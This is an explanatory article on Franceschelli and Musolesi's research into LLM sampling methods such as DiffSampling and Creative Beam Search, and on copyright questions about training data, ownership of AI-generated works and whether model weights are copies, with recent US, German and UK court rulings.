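They borrow a theory from the computer scientist John Hewitt and colleagues, who treat a model's probabilities as a mixture of two distributions. One covers only the tokens that could properly come next. The other spreads a little probability over every token, because training heavily penalizes a model for giving zero probability to a token that then occurs. A good method should sample only from the proper tokens, but no clear boundary separates them from the rest.

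Franceschelli and Musolesi look for the steepest drop. The program sorts the tokens from most to least probable and calculates the difference between each probability and the next:

$$\Delta p(x^{[n]}) = p(x^{[n+1]}) - p(x^{[n]})$$

The method keeps every token up to the most negative difference, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Any change of temperature comes after the cut, so it can't bring back a discarded token.

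In one example, a small model has to complete a sentence about computer systems that can do something. It gives "generate" a probability of 37.3%, "produce" 25.0%, "understand" 7.3% and "create" 3.7%. The steepest drop comes after "produce", so DiffSampling-cut, the basic version, chooses between "generate" and "produce". This is safe but strict, since "understand" and "create" would also make sense.

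Two looser versions, DiffSampling-lb and DiffSampling-minp, build on existing methods. The first builds on nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 90%. In the example, this cutoff arbitrarily keeps a comma at 0.339% and drops "read" at 0.325%. DiffSampling-lb looks for the steepest drop in probability only after the 90% point, so it also keeps "read" and two more verbs with nearly the same probability. DiffSampling-minp applies the same approach to min-p sampling, which drops tokens below a set fraction of the top token's probability.

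The argument that the steepest drop falls among the proper tokens is plausible but not a proof. Even if it is right, the cut may come far too early. When many continuations are reasonable, the steepest drop may come right after the first token, even if that token is fairly improbable. DiffSampling-cut then takes the most probable token, as greedy decoding always does, in a situation where a writer would have the most freedom. Franceschelli and Musolesi introduced the looser versions to address this.

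In the early version of the experiments, DiffSampling-cut solved 21.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 20.6% for greedy decoding and 20.0% for nucleus sampling. DiffSampling-lb solved 20.9%, and its answers differed in wording from the greedy ones almost as much as nucleus sampling's did. When a model not trained to follow instructions summarized news articles, DiffSampling-cut matched the reference summaries better than nucleus sampling did, but its summaries stayed far closer to the greedy output than nucleus sampling's did.

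That version also included a method that reweighted tokens according to the drops. Franceschelli and Musolesi tested it on the divergent association task, which asks for a list of nouns that are as unrelated as possible. An instruction-trained Llama using this method produced 14 invalid lists in 100 attempts, compared with 36 for nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1.5, though its valid lists scored slightly lower. They later replaced reweighting with DiffSampling-minp and added story generation as a fourth task.

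Franceschelli and Musolesi also became more cautious about the results. In the October 2025 revision, they summarised the method as at least equal in quality to the ones it builds on, "while potentially improving output diversity". The published abstract kept the finding about quality but replaced the remark about diversity with the observation that the method samples from a larger set of tokens. A larger set allows more varied text but doesn't guarantee it. DiffSampling therefore looks like a refinement of standard sampling that takes little extra computation and has a modest effect on originality. It also can't remove anything the model has memorised, although it may make the model less likely to reproduce it.

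### Choosing among drafts and learning to explore

Creative Beam Search (2024) also leaves the model unchanged, but it works on whole responses. It generates several candidates with a search method that favors differences between them, then uses the same language model to judge which is best. This loosely imitates a person who drafts several versions before choosing one. In a qualitative experiment, Franceschelli and Musolesi found that the chosen responses could be better than those from standard sampling, and that the judging step contributed to the improvement. However, because the same model does the judging, it may favor the typical text that the search was meant to avoid.

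Some of Franceschelli's other work, such as the 2024 dreaming experiment, applies similar ideas to reinforcement learning itself. The 2025 paper on complexity-driven policy optimisation replaces the usual bonus for random behaviour with one for behaviour that is varied but structured. The molecular design paper from the same year applies reinforcement learning to chemistry, where a program can calculate some of the properties that make a new molecule useful.

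## Copyright in training data, model weights and generated works

Franceschelli's published work on copyright began with his 2019 book, subtitled *Opere d'arte e intelligenza artificiale: il curioso caso del diritto d'autore* ("Works of art and artificial intelligence: the curious case of copyright"). In it he distinguished three possible owners of a machine-made work: the programmer, the person who makes the necessary arrangements and the user. In *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Franceschelli and Musolesi kept these three candidates and also asked whether developers may train models on protected works. The journal *Data & Policy* published the paper in 2022.

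A third question, whether a trained model is itself a copy of its training data, took up a few paragraphs of that paper and was the subject of another in 2024. The thesis covers all three questions, and Franceschelli lists its restriction to US and EU law among its limitations.

### Training on protected works

Developers have to copy works to train on them, and copyright gives authors control over copying. This isn't a problem if the copyright has expired or the owner has licensed the use. Otherwise the developer needs an exception, and the US and the EU have very different ones.

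Under fair use, the American exception, a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Franceschelli and Musolesi found that these factors gave no clear answer for generative models. Developers take whole works, but copyright protects expression, not ideas or facts, so a program that extracts only facts and correlations arguably takes nothing substantial. A generative model is a harder case because it may learn from an author's expressive choices. Franceschelli and Musolesi thought the harm to any one work's market would usually be small because developers train on so many works, unless they used only a few authors.

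For them, the key question was whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new and does not substitute for the original. They therefore advised developers to make their models diverge from the training data, which also gives Franceschelli's research on originality a legal purpose. They concluded that fair use might cover the training of generative models, but that only the courts could settle the question.

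American judges have since begun to do so. In *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, Dorrell describes two cases that authors brought over the training of language models, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both judges found the training transformative and ruled mostly for the companies. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup made an exception for pirated books, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

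The judges disagreed about market harm. Alsup compared complaints about competition from a model to complaints that schools teach children to write. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He ruled for Meta only because the authors had presented such weak evidence of this "market dilution", which he expected to decide many later cases.

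Franceschelli and Musolesi had largely overlooked market dilution. They asked whether a generated work would resemble a particular protected one, but dilution doesn't require any resemblance. Thousands of competent machine-written romances could ruin a romance novelist's sales even if none of them copied the novelist's work.

Their argument was stronger for a category they took from the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, "market-encroaching" uses, which threaten the market for the training data itself. Ross Intelligence trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw, a rival service that Thomson Reuters owns. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The decision offers limited guidance on language models, because the judges specified that this was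 not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes.

The EU has more specific rules. A 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to which they have lawful access, and keep the copies to verify their results. Article 4 lets anyone else copy such works and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use. Franceschelli and Musolesi read both articles as covering the training of generative models.

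They consider the opt-out in Article 4 ethically essential but doubt that it is practical. A developer with a very large dataset can't easily tell which owners have objected, especially for works acquired before the directive existed. They suggest adding a term on training to standard licences, next to the usual one on commercial use. They regret that Article 3 doesn't let researchers publish their training data, which makes results hard to check. They prefer a German rule that allows sharing within a limited circle of scientists.

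They used GitHub's coding assistant Copilot as a test case because its developers trained it partly on free software. They wrote that programmers choose licences such as the GNU GPL to prevent commercial use. This is wrong, because the GPL permits commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Their concern still applies, since a company could train a model on shared code and share nothing in return if fair use covers the training.

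The press became interested in these questions at about the same time. The news list on Franceschelli's website includes short interviews with The Verge about AI and copyright in November 2022 and with IEEE Spectrum about intellectual property in June 2023. The Atlantic interviewed him about opt-outs in October 2023, and Business Insider about the legality of training in November 2023.

European courts are still deciding how far copyright exceptions extend. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026 in a stock photographer's case against a non-profit association that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs.

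### Ownership of generated works

Someone who uses a model as a tool and directs the result is the author. Franceschelli thinks the same is arguably true of someone who lets the model work alone, rejects most of what it makes and keeps the best. If the machine did everything, nobody owns the work. Copyright generally requires a reflection of the author's personality in EU law, and at least a little human creativity in US law. In Britain, Ireland, India and several other countries, the author of a computer-generated work is instead whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation.

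Franceschelli would give the economic rights, such as the right to sell copies, to the person who lawfully runs the model, even if that person contributed nothing creative.

He reaches this position partly by elimination. The programmer makes the output possible but doesn't bring it about, and he compares giving the programmer the rights to holding a knife manufacturer responsible for a murder. The person who made the arrangements is often hard to identify. His example is Botnik, a website whose predictive keyboard starts with John Keats's poems as its source. A visitor who keeps clicking the first suggested word ends up with a new text. The visitor has arranged almost nothing, but whoever loaded the poems had no part in producing that text.

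He also compares the user to an employer, who under the American work-made-for-hire doctrine owns what employees produce as part of their jobs. The developers need no further reward because they have either sold access to the program or given it away. Franceschelli and Musolesi advise developers to state in their terms of service who owns the output.

But elimination shows only that the user has a better claim than the other two candidates, not that anyone should own the work. Franceschelli argues for ownership mainly on the ground that a user who can own a work has a reason to publish it. This argument was stronger when generating something worth publishing took effort. Dorrell quotes the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who says that we need copyright "only if we think we won't get enough creation without it", and a shortage of machine-made text or images seems unlikely.

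Franceschelli and Musolesi also fear that clients would abandon human artists for machine-made works that anyone can use for free. Giving users copyright would do little to prevent this, because a client could still generate a new picture for almost nothing, no matter who owns the existing ones. Their best argument is that if only human work is protected, people will be tempted to lie about how they made something.

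Franceschelli's account of the law has held up better than his proposal for changing it. In 2020 the European Parliament backed a similar idea, that the rights should go to whoever lawfully prepares and publishes the work. The 2021 paper treated this as a likely direction for EU law, but the thesis acknowledges that the European Commission did not take it up. In the US, the Copyright Office still refuses to register purely AI-generated works. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that the Supreme Court left that position standing in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

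### Model weights as compressed data

In 2021 Franceschelli and Musolesi thought that a model's weights would not usually count as even a partial reproduction of the training data. They made an exception for an overfitted model, one that has learned its examples so closely that it reproduces them.

Three years later, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) went much further in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*. They argue that the weights of any large generative model are a compressed version of its training data, and therefore either a copy of that data or, more likely, a derivative work, which is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation or a film adaptation.

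The argument starts from the training target. Training adjusts the weights $W$ to reduce the loss

$$L(W) = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}; W)$$

which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token $x_i$ of the training text. In information theory, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token of probability $p$, so a model with a lower loss can encode the same text in fewer bits. Other researchers had already used trained language models to compress files in this way. Franceschelli and colleagues make the stronger claim that training itself is compression. On their account, the training program does the compressing and the weights are the compressed file. Running the model decompresses it, and the prompt is the key that determines what comes out.

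To show that the weights hold actual wording, they used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 to be grammatical but meaningless. A model that had learned only how English works should give it a very low probability. But after "Colorless", Meta's Llama-3-70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gave each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9. The model had clearly memorised the sentence. But the sentence is one of the most quoted in linguistics, so the test shows very little about whether a model would memorise a novel that appears in its training data once.

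They then compare sizes. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and each takes 17 bits to store, which makes 255 trillion bits. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 1.1 trillion bits, so the data is roughly 230 times larger than the model. (The 2024 paper gives both totals a million times too high, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

A zipped novel is still a copy of the novel, although nobody can read it in that form. By the same reasoning, Franceschelli and colleagues would call a model's weights a copy of a training work if the text the model produces differs only slightly from the original, and a derivative work if it differs substantially. They apply this to each training work separately because copyright in a collection as a whole requires an original selection, which developers do not make when they collect as much of the web as they can.

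If the weights derive from the training data, the main consequence is that the model's output derives from it too. Franceschelli and colleagues think that the EU's mining exceptions cover making the model but not using it to generate new works, and that fair use is less likely to cover generation when the output competes with the originals. Generating anything would then require permission from the copyright owners of the training works, who could ask for payment. Authors would also keep their moral rights, such as the right to be named, even after their economic rights had expired. Fine-tuned models and new models trained on AI-generated text would also derive from the original training data.

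Developers could also gain protection from the EU's separate database right, which rewards investment. They would struggle to claim copyright in the weights, which may have no human author.

### A recited lyric and a learned style

The argument is strongest for a model that can recite a text. When the untrained Llama recited Stevenson's "My Shadow", the prompt contained none of the poem, so the wording must have come from the weights. Stevenson died in 1894 and anyone can use the poem freely, but a model could also recite a song lyric still under copyright. Nobody could point to the numbers that hold the lyric, but that would be a weak reason to deny that the weights contain a copy.

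Suppose a model has learned only a songwriter's style. It can write new verses with her favourite rhymes and her habit of ending on a question, but no prompt can make it reproduce a line she wrote. Her songs changed the weights, and in that sense the weights derive from them. But copyright does not cover style, and a derivative work normally has to take some of the original's expression. In this case, the compression argument shows that her songs influenced the model, but not that the weights infringe her copyright.

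Most training works are probably closer to the second case, and the paper's figures support this. If the model divided its capacity equally, each token of training text would get about 0.07 bits. Even if good compression reduced it from 17 bits per token to 2, the text would still need 30 trillion bits, about 27 times what the weights can hold, so most of the exact wording must be gone.

Franceschelli and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that training loses more of some works than others when it compresses them, and that many reconstructions will be poor, but they reply that single works can still be recovered "at least in principle" and that better techniques may recover more. That is probably true of works that appear many times in the data. Researchers may well find more memorised text than they have so far, but no technique can extract information that the weights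 do not contain.

A narrower claim still holds, that the weights contain copies of some works and that a copyright owner has to show theirs is among them. This is enough to make a developer liable for a lyric that the model reproduces, but it doesn't justify requiring permission from every author in the training data for every output. That requirement would be unworkable anyway for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

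### The Munich and London rulings

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model contains copies, and they seemed to reach opposite conclusions. There is no indication that either court relied on the compression paper.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, brought the Munich case against OpenAI over nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court accepted that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and ruled that both this memorisation and the chatbot's output were reproductions under copyright law. It largely upheld GEMA's claims, including the claim for damages.

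This is very close to what Franceschelli and colleagues had argued about recited text, but the court was stricter about training. They thought that the mining exceptions covered making a model even if the model was a copy. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to preparing the training data but not to the training itself. DeBandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reads the ruling more narrowly, as allowing training under the exception provided that the model doesn't memorise protected works. The difference matters to developers because the exception would be of little use to them on the first reading.

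On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, the Suno judgment was not final and OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model outside the UK, so Getty dropped its claim about the training and argued that the model was an "infringing copy" imported into the country. The High Court rejected that argument. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored any infringing copies of Getty's photographs.

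Getty never made the compression argument, so the ruling does not defeat it. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not claim that the model was a copy or stored copies. It claimed that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy, as long as making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that a model may produce images nearly identical to its training images although it doesn't store them. Franceschelli and colleagues answer this well by arguing that if a short prompt produces a nearly identical photograph, the details must have been in the weights.

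Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in the UK for a model that contains no copies, and British claimants would have little need for the compression argument.

Courts can also decide many cases on the output alone. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. A developer can reduce that risk by filtering out recited text. But if the weights are a copy, as the Munich court held, filtering the output is not enough, and anyone who distributes the model may also be distributing the lyrics.
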